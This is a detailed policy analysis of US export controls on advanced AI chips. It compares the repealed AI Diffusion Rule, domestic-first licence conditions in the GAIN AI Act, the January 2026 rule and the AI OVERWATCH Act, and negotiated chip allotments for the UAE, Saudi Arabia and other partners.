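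This is a reasonable case for inspecting large data centres where smuggling is likely, but a weaker one for giving Portugal and Kazakhstan the same ceiling. BIS said it had exempted countries whose governments had taken measures against diversion and whose companies were likely to use advanced AI in ways that served shared interests. It did not publish an assessment of each country against these criteria.

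### The objections

Only 10 of the European Union's 27 members were exempt. On the day BIS released the rule, the European Commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič said they were concerned about it and described the EU as an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Poland's government also objected. Poland was spending a larger share of its national income on defence than any other NATO member, but the rule put it back in the middle group of countries for chip exports, which it had left in 1999.

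The rule also conflicted with the EU's single market, in which goods move freely between members. A German company buying chips under the allies' exemption had to certify that it would not pass them to a company based in Poland without American permission.

Nvidia opposed the rule from the start, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). TechRound reports that companies warned that buyers would turn to Chinese suppliers if bureaucracy delayed American chips. In 2025 this was more of a long-term danger, because China could not make enough advanced chips for its own companies. When the Commerce Department dropped the rule, it initially warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world would violate American export controls. A country that had used up its allowance of American chips might therefore have had trouble buying Chinese ones legally.

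### Withdrawal and repeal

The Commerce Department announced on May 13, 2025, that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. BIS called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and said it would hold back American innovation, as Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* reports. The administration also argued that the rule would have damaged relations with other countries, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*. The complaint about complexity was fair, because a company had to consider where it and its parent were based, where the chips would go, who else had bought some, and the current quarter.

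A month after the rule's end was announced, exporters still didn't know which requirements they had to follow. According to Export Compliance Daily's *State of BIS AI Chip Controls Is Incredibly Unclear Industry Officials Say* (2025), Felice Laird, a trade consultant and former Commerce Department official, said she would advise companies to comply with the rules as published. A year after the announcement, GAO confirmed in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule was still legally in effect, and concluded that the decision not to enforce it was itself a rule that the department should have submitted to Congress.

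BIS sent a replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). Commerce formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule that November, according to Gayed's *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026). The new rule restored the earlier licence requirements for listed groups of countries and extended them to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand because of the risk of diversion. Qualifying US-headquartered buyers are exempt in those five countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also requires a licence for chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Officials kept the preference for American owners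 and the concern about diversion but dropped national ceilings.

BIS never enforced the ceilings, so nobody can say from experience whether they would have reduced smuggling or sent buyers to Huawei. Some companies may have hurried orders or delayed projects between January and May 2025, but demand was growing so quickly that this would be hard to detect. No country had qualified for a higher ceiling by July 2025, according to CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025), a copy of the regulations. This is weak evidence of whether governments would have given the assurances, because they had only four months before the reason to do so disappeared.

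The political damage is better documented. Allies complained as soon as they saw the list, while any security benefit would have taken years to appear. The three-year timetable also gave companies much less certainty than BIS had promised, because a new administration could stop enforcing it with a press release. A foreign government considering tighter controls of its own in return for more chips would have good reason to ask how long the American offer would last.

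The ceilings would not have guaranteed American buyers any chips. If Poland had reached its limit during a shortage, Nvidia would have sold to the next buyer in its queue, which might have been a company in Ohio or Germany. In 2025, some members of Congress proposed a more direct preference for American buyers in the GAIN AI Act.

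## Domestic-first conditions on export licences

A domestic-first condition lets a company export a chip only if buyers at home will not go short as a result. American lawmakers and officials have drafted three sets of such conditions since 2025, all for sales to China and other countries of concern. Congress considered the GAIN AI Act in 2025 and dropped it. The Commerce Department put similar conditions into a rule in January 2026, and by that December the AI OVERWATCH Act was in a defence bill that Congress expected to pass within days. The three texts differ over who must show that American buyers are protected, and over whether a delay in filling an American order blocks an export that did not cause it.

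### A right of first refusal

Three Republican and three Democratic senators, led by Jim Banks of Indiana, sponsored the U.S. Senate's *GAIN AI Act of 2025*. The bill would require a company to get a licence before sending an advanced data-centre chip to any buyer that is located in a country of concern or has its headquarters or ultimate parent company there. To get the licence, the company would first have to certify that "United States persons" had a right of first refusal, meaning a chance to buy the chips before they went abroad. In American export law, "United States persons" generally means US citizens, permanent residents and companies organised under American law.

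Suppose Nvidia wants to sell 10,000 H200s to a Chinese cloud company. It publishes a notice and waits at least 15 business days for American buyers to respond. On the last day, a start-up in Texas asks for 2,000 of the chips. The start-up then has 15 business days to take "material steps" towards completing the purchase. The Commerce Department would have to define these steps, which might mean signing a contract or paying a deposit. If the start-up takes them, Nvidia must give it preference over the Chinese company. The procedure takes about three weeks if no American buyer responds and up to six if one does.

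The exporter would also have to certify three things about its wider business:

- It has no backlog of American requests for the chip, or for a comparable chip that uses a substantially similar production process, infrastructure or supply.
- It cannot reasonably foresee that the export will create such a backlog, or reduce critical production capacity for American buyers, in the next 12 months.
- It does not offer foreign buyers better prices or terms for the chip than it offers Americans.

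The Commerce Department would have to refuse any application that came without these certifications.

In a shortage, the backlog clause would matter much more than the right of first refusal. TSMC makes the H200 and Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips with the same 4-nanometre process and the same kind of packaging, so one overdue American order for Blackwells could block the export of H200s. This could happen even if the displacement rate were zero, for example because the Blackwells were waiting for a circuit board and cancelling the export would not speed them up.

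How often this happened would depend on what counts as overdue. A request joins the backlog only if the seller cannot fill it within "commercially standard production and delivery lead times". If the standard wait has grown to a year, an 11-month-old request is not in the backlog.

The bill also bars federal officials from choosing among American buyers who want the same chips. If Microsoft and the Texas start-up both asked for all 10,000 H200s, Nvidia would decide between them. This keeps export licensing separate from the priority orders of the Defense Production Act. It also limits how much the bill could help small companies and universities. They would rank ahead of a Chinese customer, but Nvidia could still serve its largest American customers first.

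### The House version, and the confusion about allies

John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House select committee on China, sponsored the U.S. House of Representatives' *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025). The bill has nearly the same tests, but its notice period is 15 days rather than 15 business days, which would give American buyers almost a week less to respond. Its backlog clause covers "comparable" chips without mentioning shared production lines, which leaves more room to argue that an H200 and a Blackwell are not comparable.

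The House bill also requires the American buyer to accept the terms the exporter is offering for the chips. If a Chinese company had agreed to pay $40,000 for each H200, the Texas start-up would presumably have to match that. The Senate bill has no such requirement, so the start-up could argue that it was entitled to the usual American price. The Senate bill also protects the seller's commercial secrets, including customer names, contract terms, delivery schedules and prices. That is reasonable, but it would make it harder for an American buyer to check whether an offer was fair.

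Both bills, as introduced, apply the licence requirement and the right of first refusal only to sales to countries of concern. Nvidia could therefore sell its whole output to Germany or Japan without first offering any chips to American buyers. Early press reports in September 2025 described a bill that would put American buyers ahead of all foreign buyers, including allies. Those reports may reflect an early draft, which contained a statement of policy against exporting advanced chips to foreign entities while Americans were waiting for them.

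The pricing certification covers allies too, because it applies to "foreign persons" in general. A discount for a Japanese customer could therefore stop Nvidia from certifying an export of the same chip to China. Otherwise, the bills neither give American buyers priority over allied buyers nor protect allied buyers. An overdue order from a Japanese company, for example, would not count as backlog.

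### Why the defence bill left it out

The Senate passed the GAIN AI Act in October 2025 as part of its defence bill for fiscal 2026. The House had not passed an equivalent, and the negotiators who reconciled the two chambers' bills left the Act out of the final version that December.

Nvidia led the lobbying against the Act and the White House backed the effort, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). Huang told reporters in Washington that the Act would hurt the United States even more than the AI Diffusion Rule. Some of Nvidia's biggest customers supported the Act, Microsoft publicly and Amazon reportedly in private conversations with Senate staff. Both had a commercial interest in it, since they would have gained priority over Chinese rivals and could have qualified for its licence exemption for trusted United States persons.

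President Trump announced within days that he would allow H200 sales to China. The White House already had reason to dislike a law that set conditions exporters might be unable to meet. If the GAIN AI Act had been in force, a few overdue orders from American customers could have blocked the sales Trump had just promised.

### The rule of January 2026

The administration then adopted a milder form of the same idea in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on January 15. For buyers in China and Macau, only chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second qualify for case-by-case review. The H200, with a TPP of about 15,800, is well within these limits, and AMD's MI325X is just under the TPP limit. The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when the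 Bureau published the rule. This stops companies from designing a new chip for China that falls just below the limits, as Nvidia did with the H20.

An exporter must certify, with supporting data, that there is enough of the product in the United States. It must not fill a Chinese order if that would delay any existing or new order from a customer in the United States for any of its advanced chips, allowing for normal lead times. It must also certify that making the exported chips will not divert foundry capacity that would otherwise serve American end users. Because new orders count, the obligation continues after the Bureau grants the licence. If an American order arrives later and the Chinese shipment would delay it, the exporter must hold back the shipment.

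Unlike the GAIN AI Act's backlog clause, this test blocks an export over a late American order only if the export itself causes the delay. It therefore comes much closer to measuring displacement.

The rule also protects a different group of buyers. The GAIN AI Act covers American buyers wherever their data centres are, while the rule covers customers in the United States who will use the chips there. An American cloud company's order for a data centre in Finland would count under the Act but not under the rule. A German company's order for a data centre in Texas would count under the rule, but it would count under the Act only if an American subsidiary placed it.

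The remaining certifications deal mainly with security. The exporter must describe how the Chinese buyer screens its own customers, list remote users from China and several other countries, and confirm that the chips are not for military use. An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment, and the testing must take place in the United States. The Bureau expected about 100 more licence applications a year, since exporters are more likely to apply when refusal is not the default.

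The supply conditions do not mention allies, so a shipment to China could delay a Japanese or British order without breaking any of the conditions. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), by Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, points out this omission.

### What half of American sales comes to

The rule also requires an exporter to show that the total computing power of a given chip sent to China and Macau will be no more than 50% of the total shipped to American customers for use in the United States. The rule measures computing power in total processing performance (TPP), but because it compares shipments of the same chip, the 50% limit applies equally to the number of chips.

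CNAS estimated what this would allow for the H200. It started with Epoch AI's estimate that Nvidia had sold 4.3 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, by the end of 2025. Since the H200 went into commercial use only in the second quarter of 2024, CNAS attributed about two million of these sales to it. To estimate the American share, it used Epoch AI's data on AI supercomputers. The United States had 74.4% of the world's computing power in early 2025, and all other countries except China had 11.5%. The American share outside China was therefore 74.4 ÷ 85.9, or about 87%, which CNAS put at roughly 85%. The rest is simple:

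2,000,000 chips sold × 85% used in the United States = 1,700,000

1,700,000 × 50% = 850,000 chips for China

Adding AMD's MI325X raises China's total allowance to the equivalent of about 890,000 H200s. CNAS compared this with estimated Chinese production in 2026, equivalent to 390,000 H200s, and with OpenAI's computing power in late 2025, which was only slightly larger than the allowance. If the US government also licensed the other chips covered by the rule, such as the H100, the total could reach the equivalent of 2.3 million H200s. CNAS thought this unlikely because the government would not collect its 25% charge on those chips.

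The estimate depends on Nvidia's total H200 sales and the American share of them. If Nvidia had sold 1.5 million H200s instead of two million, the cap would be about 640,000. Each change of five percentage points in the American share moves the cap by 50,000. The share used here is an average for all AI chips, and the American share of H200 sales may be higher or lower.

The cap counts every chip sold since the product's launch, including those that American companies bought in 2024. American demand for the H200 has since largely moved to newer processors. Nvidia could therefore send China the whole allowance of 850,000 in a single year when it sold almost no H200s at home. The cap may keep China's stock of each chip below America's, but it does very little for an American company waiting for a delivery now.

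### The tariff and the first sales

The day after the Bureau announced the rule, Trump imposed a 25% import tariff on the H200 and the MI325X. TSMC makes these chips in Taiwan, but the rule covers only exports from the United States, so a chip for China must first enter the United States, where the laboratory tests it. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but the importer pays this tariff when the chip enters the United States. CNAS describes the result as an export fee in effect.

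Trump's proclamation exempts chips for most domestic uses from the tariff, including American data centres, start-ups, research and development, repairs, the public sector, and consumer and industrial products outside data centres. On a chip with a customs value of $30,000, the tariff is $7,500. An American data centre pays no tariff, while on a Chinese sale either the buyer pays more or Nvidia keeps less. If both customers paid the same price, Nvidia would earn more from the American one. The tariff therefore mildly favours domestic buyers, though a Chinese company with few alternatives might be willing to pay enough to offset it.

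A chip shipped directly from Taiwan to an ally avoids the tariff because it never enters the United States, but one that passes through an American warehouse on its way to Germany would not qualify for the domestic exemptions.

American law keeps individual licence applications confidential, so most of the evidence on sales comes from the companies. In late February 2026, Nvidia told investors that the American government had approved small quantities of H200s for Chinese customers, but that the company had not yet earned any revenue from them. The Chinese government was also discouraging purchases at the time. Those first weeks therefore gave no evidence on whether exports to China would delay American orders.

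### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Under both the GAIN AI Act and the January rule, the seller must certify that the sale will not hurt American buyers. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) would have the government certify this instead. Banks introduced the bill on April 30, 2026, with Democrat Elizabeth Warren and four other senators, three months after a House committee approved its own version.

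At least 30 days before approving a licence, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security would have to send two congressional committees the application, the proposed licence and several certifications. The notice period would be 60 days for most of the summer, when Congress is usually away. One certification must state that the licence will not harm the American defence industrial base, including the availability of chips for United States persons. This certification also covers major components "such as high-bandwidth memory", which neither the GAIN AI Act nor the January rule names. Another must state that the sale will not reduce the American lead over the buyer's country in total installed computing power. The Bureau would have to attach the analysis behind each certification.

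The waiting period would give Congress time to object, but the bill contains no special procedure for blocking a licence. Lawmakers who disagreed with an analysis would have to pass an ordinary law or put political pressure on the administration.

These certifications apply to less advanced chips like the H200. The Senate bill would ban sales of any data-centre chip with a TPP of 21,000 or more, and of most chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more that first went on sale after January 1, 2026. It would also cancel existing licences for countries of concern and freeze new ones until two weeks after the administration gives Congress a national AI strategy.

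Allies get slightly more attention in this bill than in the other two texts. It directs the Bureau to consider extending its licence exemption for trusted American companies to some allied countries. But the supply certification covers only American buyers, so officials could approve a sale to China that left a South Korean company short of chips.

The bill's main provisions reached the defence bill for fiscal 2027. Banks first got the Act into the Senate's version in July, as WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reports. It then had to survive negotiations with the House, the stage at which the GAIN AI Act had failed. Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to its inclusion in early December, shortly before senators questioned Huang at a hearing about the diversion of Nvidia chips to China. The hearing increased support in both parties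 for tighter controls.

The final text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) came out on December 8. It includes the AI OVERWATCH Act and two related bills on chip security and chipmaking equipment. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the House could vote on the bill that week. The Senate would then have to pass it and the president sign it. As of December 9, the supply certification was still in the bill but was not yet law.

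The version in the defence bill looks milder than the one Banks introduced. In WBIW's *Banks secures inclusion of his Overwatch Act in NDAA* (2026), he describes it as writing Trump's existing policy into law. It prohibits sales of the most advanced chips to countries of concern for at least 18 months, whereas the original ban had no end date. Banks's list of key provisions does not mention cancelling existing licences. The list describes the supply certification much as the January rule does, requiring that exports not undermine American supply or divert global foundry capacity. It does not mention high-bandwidth memory, though a memory shortage could still undermine American supply.

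### One shipment under three tests

Suppose again that Nvidia wants to send 10,000 H200s to a Chinese company that meets all the security conditions. The supply tests would treat other customers' orders differently:

| Situation | GAIN AI Act (Senate bill) | January 2026 rule | AI OVERWATCH Act (as introduced) |
|---|---|---|---|
| An American company wants the same H200s | Nvidia must offer them to it first | Nvidia must not delay its order | Officials must certify that American buyers can still get chips |
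| An American order for Blackwells is late for an unrelated reason | Blocks the licence | No effect | Probably no effect |
| The export would delay an American order for Blackwells | Blocks the licence if Nvidia can foresee a backlog | Blocks the shipment | Officials should not approve the licence |
| An American company is waiting for chips for a site in Finland | Counts as an American order | Does not count | Probably counts |
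| A German company is waiting for chips for a site in Germany | No effect | No effect | No effect |

The GAIN AI Act is the strictest of the three for an exporter with a large backlog of orders. The January rule applies the more relevant test, but relies on the exporter to assess whether it passes. The AI OVERWATCH Act gives the decision to officials, who know less than Nvidia about its production but do not profit from the sale.

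### Is there a problem to solve?

Supporters of domestic-first conditions argue that Chinese competitors should not receive advanced chips before American start-ups and universities, which have trouble getting them. Banks adds a military argument, describing AI as an arms race with the Chinese Communist Party that advanced chips will decide. Supporters can also argue that the conditions place little burden on an honest exporter. If no American buyer wants the chips, the company publishes a notice, waits three weeks and ships them.

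Nvidia said in September 2025 that the GAIN AI Act tried to solve "a problem that does not exist", because the company never deprived American customers in order to serve other countries. It also warned that the bill would restrict competition around the world. These objections are in some tension, since a test for delays to American orders should be easy to pass if exports never cause them. Nvidia has a better case against the backlog clause, which could block a sale even if it deprives no other customer.

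Whether exports displace American orders depends partly on whether the chips come from stock or new production. Reuters reported at the end of 2025 that Nvidia had about 700,000 H200-class chips in stock. Most large American customers had moved on to Blackwells, so sending those chips to China would have displaced few American orders. New H200s, however, use high-bandwidth memory that B300s also need. A B300 needs slightly more of it than two H200s, so the memory in 850,000 new H200s would be enough for about 416,000 B300s. If 700,000 of the H200s came from stock and Nvidia had to make only 150,000, the memory in the new chips would be enough for about 73,000 B300s.

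These are upper limits, because Nvidia would also need wafers, packaging and customers with electricity to turn the memory into working B300s. But CNAS notes that Micron could meet only half to two-thirds of its main customers' demand for high-bandwidth memory, and that TSMC's chief executive had described advanced capacity as "about three times short" of demand. Nvidia's claim is therefore believable for chips it has already made, but much less so for new ones.

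In a 2025 piece for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, John Villasenor raised a broader objection to the GAIN AI Act. He argued that it would weaken American leadership in AI because foreign customers who found American chips harder to buy would turn to other suppliers, and American companies would lose income that pays for research. This objection would be serious for a law that put every foreign buyer behind every American one, but it is weaker for the introduced bills, which do not restrict sales to allies. American companies may lose many of their Chinese customers anyway, since Beijing is trying to replace foreign chips.

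The White House has accepted some domestic-first conditions. It helped to remove the GAIN AI Act from one defence bill, but put milder conditions into its own rule a month later. A president can change a rule, or stop enforcing it, far more easily than a law. That freedom is useful to an administration that wants to offer chip sales in negotiations with China. CNAS criticises the rule on these grounds, calling it a statement of current policy rather than a hard constraint. The AI OVERWATCH Act would take away part of the president's freedom.

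### Can anyone check the answer?

CNAS doubts that, when factories are full, an exporter could credibly certify that its sales to China don't reduce supply to American buyers. The exporter would need to know what TSMC and the memory makers would have produced without the Chinese order, which invoices don't show.

Delays are also hard to measure, because the seller sets the delivery date. Suppose an American company orders Blackwells in March. Nvidia would normally promise them in seven months but, because it is also making H200s for China, promises nine. The chips arrive in December as agreed. The buyer has waited two extra months, but Nvidia's records show an on-time delivery. The allowance for normal lead times makes delays even harder to detect, because a long shortage gradually lengthens those lead times.

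Officials could still learn a lot from evidence companies already have. They could compare the delivery dates Nvidia quotes before and after it accepts a large Chinese order, and ask to see its contracts for wafers and memory. The January rule lets the Bureau confirm the certifications by any method it considers appropriate. The GAIN AI Act would have let it use what a company told its investors. That could have made certification harder for Nvidia, because an executive who had told shareholders that demand would exceed supply for another year would have struggled to certify that an export could not cause a backlog.

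The 50% cap is much easier to check, because the Bureau needs only shipment records and some confidence about where the chips ended up. But the cap doesn't measure displacement, because a sale within it can still take memory from an American buyer, while exceeding it may not displace anyone. The Bureau would learn more about displacement from a separate limit on newly made chips, which compete for wafers and memory. It could check compliance with that limit using production dates.

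Under the AI OVERWATCH Act, officials would face the same uncertainty as exporters, but they would have to put their reasoning in writing for Congress. That could improve their analysis, or they could end up using the same standard text for every licence. The result would depend largely on whether the Bureau has staff who understand chip production. The defence bill orders a study of the Pentagon's own semiconductor requirements, so officials may not yet have a full picture of the military demand they are supposed to protect.

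Nobody would have to do this analysis for allies. CNAS warns that the United States will have to weigh chip sales to China against its programme for exporting American AI to friendly countries and against Pax Silica, its initiative with trusted partners on secure supply chains. A Japanese or Polish company that lost its place to a Chinese buyer would have no grounds for complaint under any of the three texts. Its government would have to negotiate a share directly with Washington.

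## Negotiated allotments for partner states

A government can also allocate scarce chips by negotiating a deal with a partner state. The partner gets permission to buy chips and in return invests in the supplier's country, accepts security conditions or supports the supplier's foreign policy. The United States has done this most openly with the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia since May 2025. In March 2026 it considered a rule that would have extended this method to almost every country, but withdrew it within days.

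Under these agreements, the US government has promised not to block chip sales, but it hasn't ordered anyone to make the chips. A Gulf company with a licence for 35,000 processors must still sign a contract with Nvidia and wait its turn.

### Announced, licensed and delivered

During President Trump's tour of the Gulf in May 2025, the UAE announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually use 5 gigawatts of electricity. *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (Hancock, 2026) says it would be the largest of its kind outside the United States. The campus's main project is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that G42, an AI company backed by Abu Dhabi, is developing with Nvidia and other American companies. That month, Reuters reported that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. G42 would receive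 a fifth, and American companies with data centres in the country would receive the rest.

The first licences were for much less. Microsoft said it had received permission in September 2025 to ship the equivalent of 60,400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips to the UAE. An A100 has a TPP of about 5,000, so this was roughly 300 million TPP, or about 8,400 of Nvidia's newer B200s. On November 19 the Commerce Department authorised exports to G42 and to Humain, an AI company backed by the Saudi government. Hancock reports up to 35,000 GB300s for each company, while Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) appears to treat 35,000 as the total for both. Earlier that day, Humain had said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips. Even if the full 35,000 were for Humain alone, they would be about 6% of that planned purchase.

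| Stage | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | Up to 500,000 chips a year, about 100,000 of them for G42 | 600,000 Nvidia chips planned by Humain |
| Licensed in late 2025 | Up to 35,000 GB300s for G42, plus Microsoft's licences | Up to 35,000 GB300s for Humain |
| Since July 2026 | Approved buyers need no licence | Buyers still need licences |
| Delivered | No public total | No public total |

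Some chips have arrived. AMD processors were running in Saudi Arabia and serving Humain's customers by the end of August 2026, according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). In late October, G42 still expected the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE to start operating that year, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026).

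Humain's latest plan gives a rough idea of how many chips these projects need. In October it announced that it would install about 27,000 more Nvidia processors, with the large deployments starting in mid-2027. They would use up to 84 megawatts, or about 3 kilowatts each. At that ratio, the 35,000 chips authorised for G42 would use about 110 megawatts, roughly half the power capacity of Stargate UAE's first phase and 2% of the finished campus's.

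Local companies may own much of this capacity without using it themselves. Humain's 84 megawatts include 50 for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). Humain is also planning a 500-megawatt data centre with Elon Musk's company xAI. A Saudi chip purchase can therefore add to an American company's computing power. Similarly, the UAE's split between G42 and American companies doesn't show how much of the capacity Emirati users will get.

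### What the Gulf states offered

The UAE has pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. Saudi Arabia pledged $600 billion in May 2025 and raised this to almost $1 trillion in November. The UAE also agreed to build or finance American data centres at least as large and powerful as those it was getting at home.

These figures are hard to take at face value. The UAE's annual economic output is a little over $500 billion, so to meet its pledge it would have to invest roughly a quarter of that in the United States every year for a decade. The pledge also covers many industries, and some of the money would probably have gone to the United States anyway.

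At an assumed $40,000 each, the 35,000 processors licensed so far would cost $1.4 billion, a thousandth of the UAE's investment pledge. Even 500,000 a year would cost $20 billion, against a promised $140 billion a year in investment. Chip access was one part of a much wider deal, and nobody has shown how much investment it brought in by itself.

The security conditions relate more directly to the chips. Fudan University says the UAE agreed to American security and compliance terms that included removing equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. The Commerce Department made its November 2025 approvals conditional on strict security and reporting requirements. It also has an export control officer in the UAE who works with local authorities to monitor trade in sensitive goods.

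### The UAE's list of approved buyers

In July 2026 the United States went beyond individual licences. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lets three groups of buyers receive advanced chips in the UAE without a licence:

- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors;
- G42 and its subsidiary Core42;
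- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, along with their subsidiaries.

The rule sets no limit on how many chips the listed companies can buy. Other companies can apply to join the list, and the secretary of commerce must consult the secretary of state and the national security adviser and decide within 30 days. The Commerce Department said it would look favourably on licence applications involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company.

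G42 and Core42 lose their approval on April 6, 2027, unless they have become American companies or successfully reapplied. The rule doesn't specify how an Emirati company would become American. If G42 did so, the United States could count its data centres in Abu Dhabi as American-owned computing power, even though the chips and many of the users would not have moved.

The Commerce Department justified the change partly by the UAE's role in Operation Epic Fury, the American and Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February 2026, and partly by the UAE's investments in the United States. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access* presents the change as a reward for that help. The same rule eased exports of military equipment, satellites and spacecraft. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, reports that the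 UAE joined a group made up largely of NATO members and other close allies, and that it is the only member outside the international export control regimes. Saudi Arabia and Israel are not in the group.

The list saves time for companies that have already passed a security review, but it also means that officials no longer review each new order. Licences for G42 had been contentious because the company might serve Chinese customers, and a former Commerce Department official told Freifeld that there would no longer be room for that debate within the administration. Rules against particular users and uses still apply, so officials could act on evidence of diversion.

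Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that the Emirati royal behind G42 and MGX had secretly bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company connected to Trump. Her complaint points to a general weakness of negotiated allotments. When officials are free to decide what counts as a good offer, outsiders can't easily tell whether they are pursuing the national interest or a private one.

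The department said the UAE's access would not compromise AI infrastructure construction in the United States, but the rule contains no test of this. A company selling H200s to China must certify that the sales won't hurt American orders, but a company selling newer GB300s to G42 does not have to.

### The draft of March 2026

Early in March 2026, news leaked that the Commerce Department was considering a similar approach for the rest of the world. Alper and Nellis of Reuters saw a draft that would have required permission for chip exports to allies as well as other countries, with tougher conditions for larger installations:

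| Size, in GB300s or equivalent | Main condition |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 1,000 | A possible exemption, if the seller monitored the chips and the buyer used software that stopped it from linking them to a larger cluster |
| Up to 100,000 | Assurances from the buyer's government |
| Up to 200,000 | Possible visits by American export control officials |
| 200,000 or more | Investment in American AI data centres, or security guarantees |

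Reuters reported that the draft required either investment or security guarantees for the largest projects. Fudan University, drawing on several media reports, says it required both. Either way, Washington would have had a veto over the biggest data centres in allied countries and could have asked for specific commitments in return for approval.

The draft was in some ways more generous than the AI Diffusion Rule. If a GB300 has about the same TPP as a B200, 200,000 of them have a combined TPP of 7.2 billion, nine times the Diffusion Rule's basic national ceiling. Poland could have bought far more under the draft if it accepted the conditions. But close allies such as Britain and Japan, which the Diffusion Rule had largely exempted, would have needed permission too.

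Reuters did not report how much investment the draft would have required. If a European company wanted 200,000 GB300s for a data centre in Norway and had to match the project with an American one of equal size, as the UAE agreed to do, it would need twice the capital and another 200,000 chips for the American site. During a shortage, a matching requirement would therefore make other buyers wait longer, at least until factories expanded.

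The conditions also depended on how officials counted purchases, because the top tier, according to Fudan University, applied to a single entity's purchases. A company that bought 240,000 chips would have fallen into that tier, but three companies that bought 80,000 each might have avoided it. Officials would have had to check for common ownership and shared customers, much as under the Diffusion Rule's small-order exemption.

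The Commerce Department confirmed that it was discussing new rules. It said they would not resemble the Biden administration's framework and that it wanted to formalise the approach it had used in the Middle East. Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, who had been a security official in the Biden administration, thought the draft could reduce smuggling and make the largest AI clusters more secure. But he considered its worldwide scope too broad and worried that officials wanted "negotiation leverage with allies" rather than security. An unnamed White House official told Axios that the draft did not reflect Trump's position on export controls.

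The department withdrew the draft on March 13, eight days after the first reports. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) quotes no official reason, though an administration official described the discussions as preliminary. Nvidia's shares had fallen 1.7% and AMD's 2% on the day of the leak. Disagreement inside the White House seems a more likely cause of the withdrawal than those small declines.

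Three days later, the department invited proposals under its American AI Exports Program. Groups of American companies can offer foreign customers packages of chips, data storage, AI models, security and applications. Some groups must keep a complete package ready for any suitable customer, while others can form for a single deal. The government chooses which groups to support, but the programme doesn't ration chips among countries.

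### How allies buy chips now

Most allies need no American licence, because the administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. The worldwide licence requirement remained in the regulations until November 2026, but officials applied it only to certain groups of countries and to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another state under an American arms embargo. A French company could buy 50,000 GB300s for a data centre near Paris without a licence, but a Chinese company's French subsidiary would need one. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed in May that the restriction based on a company's headquarters or parent still applied everywhere.

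For a typical ally, how soon Nvidia can fill an order matters more than how soon the Commerce Department approves an export license. Allies face no quota, but they aren't guaranteed a share of supply either. If an American cloud company reserves Nvidia's output two years ahead, a Dutch university has no agreement it can invoke to claim a share of it.

### Selling access and keeping the chips

The United States can also let a partner use advanced chips without letting it own them. An American cloud company builds a data centre in the partner country, keeps the processors and rents out computing time. The company can check who its customers are and cut off any that break the rules, which Nvidia can't do after selling a chip. The partner gets nearby computing power without buying the hardware, but the American company sets the price and can change the terms.

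The GAIN AI Act and the AI OVERWATCH Act, as introduced, both encourage this arrangement through an exemption for "trusted United States persons". These are approved American companies that could place chips they own in most foreign countries without a licence for each shipment. The U.S. Senate's AI OVERWATCH Act would require the chips to stay under the control of the trusted company or its subsidiary while in use. The exemption would exclude China and other states under an American arms embargo.

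To earn this status, a company would have to protect its chips against theft and remote misuse, screen its customers, and either undergo an annual audit or attest to its compliance. Entities based mainly in countries of concern could own no more than 10% of it in total. The standards would also have to favor chips and components from factories that support American manufacturing.

The company could not place most of its computing power abroad, so once it reached that limit, it would have to add a chip in the United States for each one it sent abroad. For example, if it had the equivalent of 600,000 GB300s in the United States and 400,000 abroad, adding 300,000 in Saudi Arabia would leave it with 700,000 abroad and 600,000 at home. It would have to add another 100,000 at home to stay within the limit.

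Like the one in the Diffusion Rule, this requirement keeps hardware in the United States without reserving any for American users. The company could also keep half its chips at home and put all its newest ones abroad, provided the total TPP balanced.

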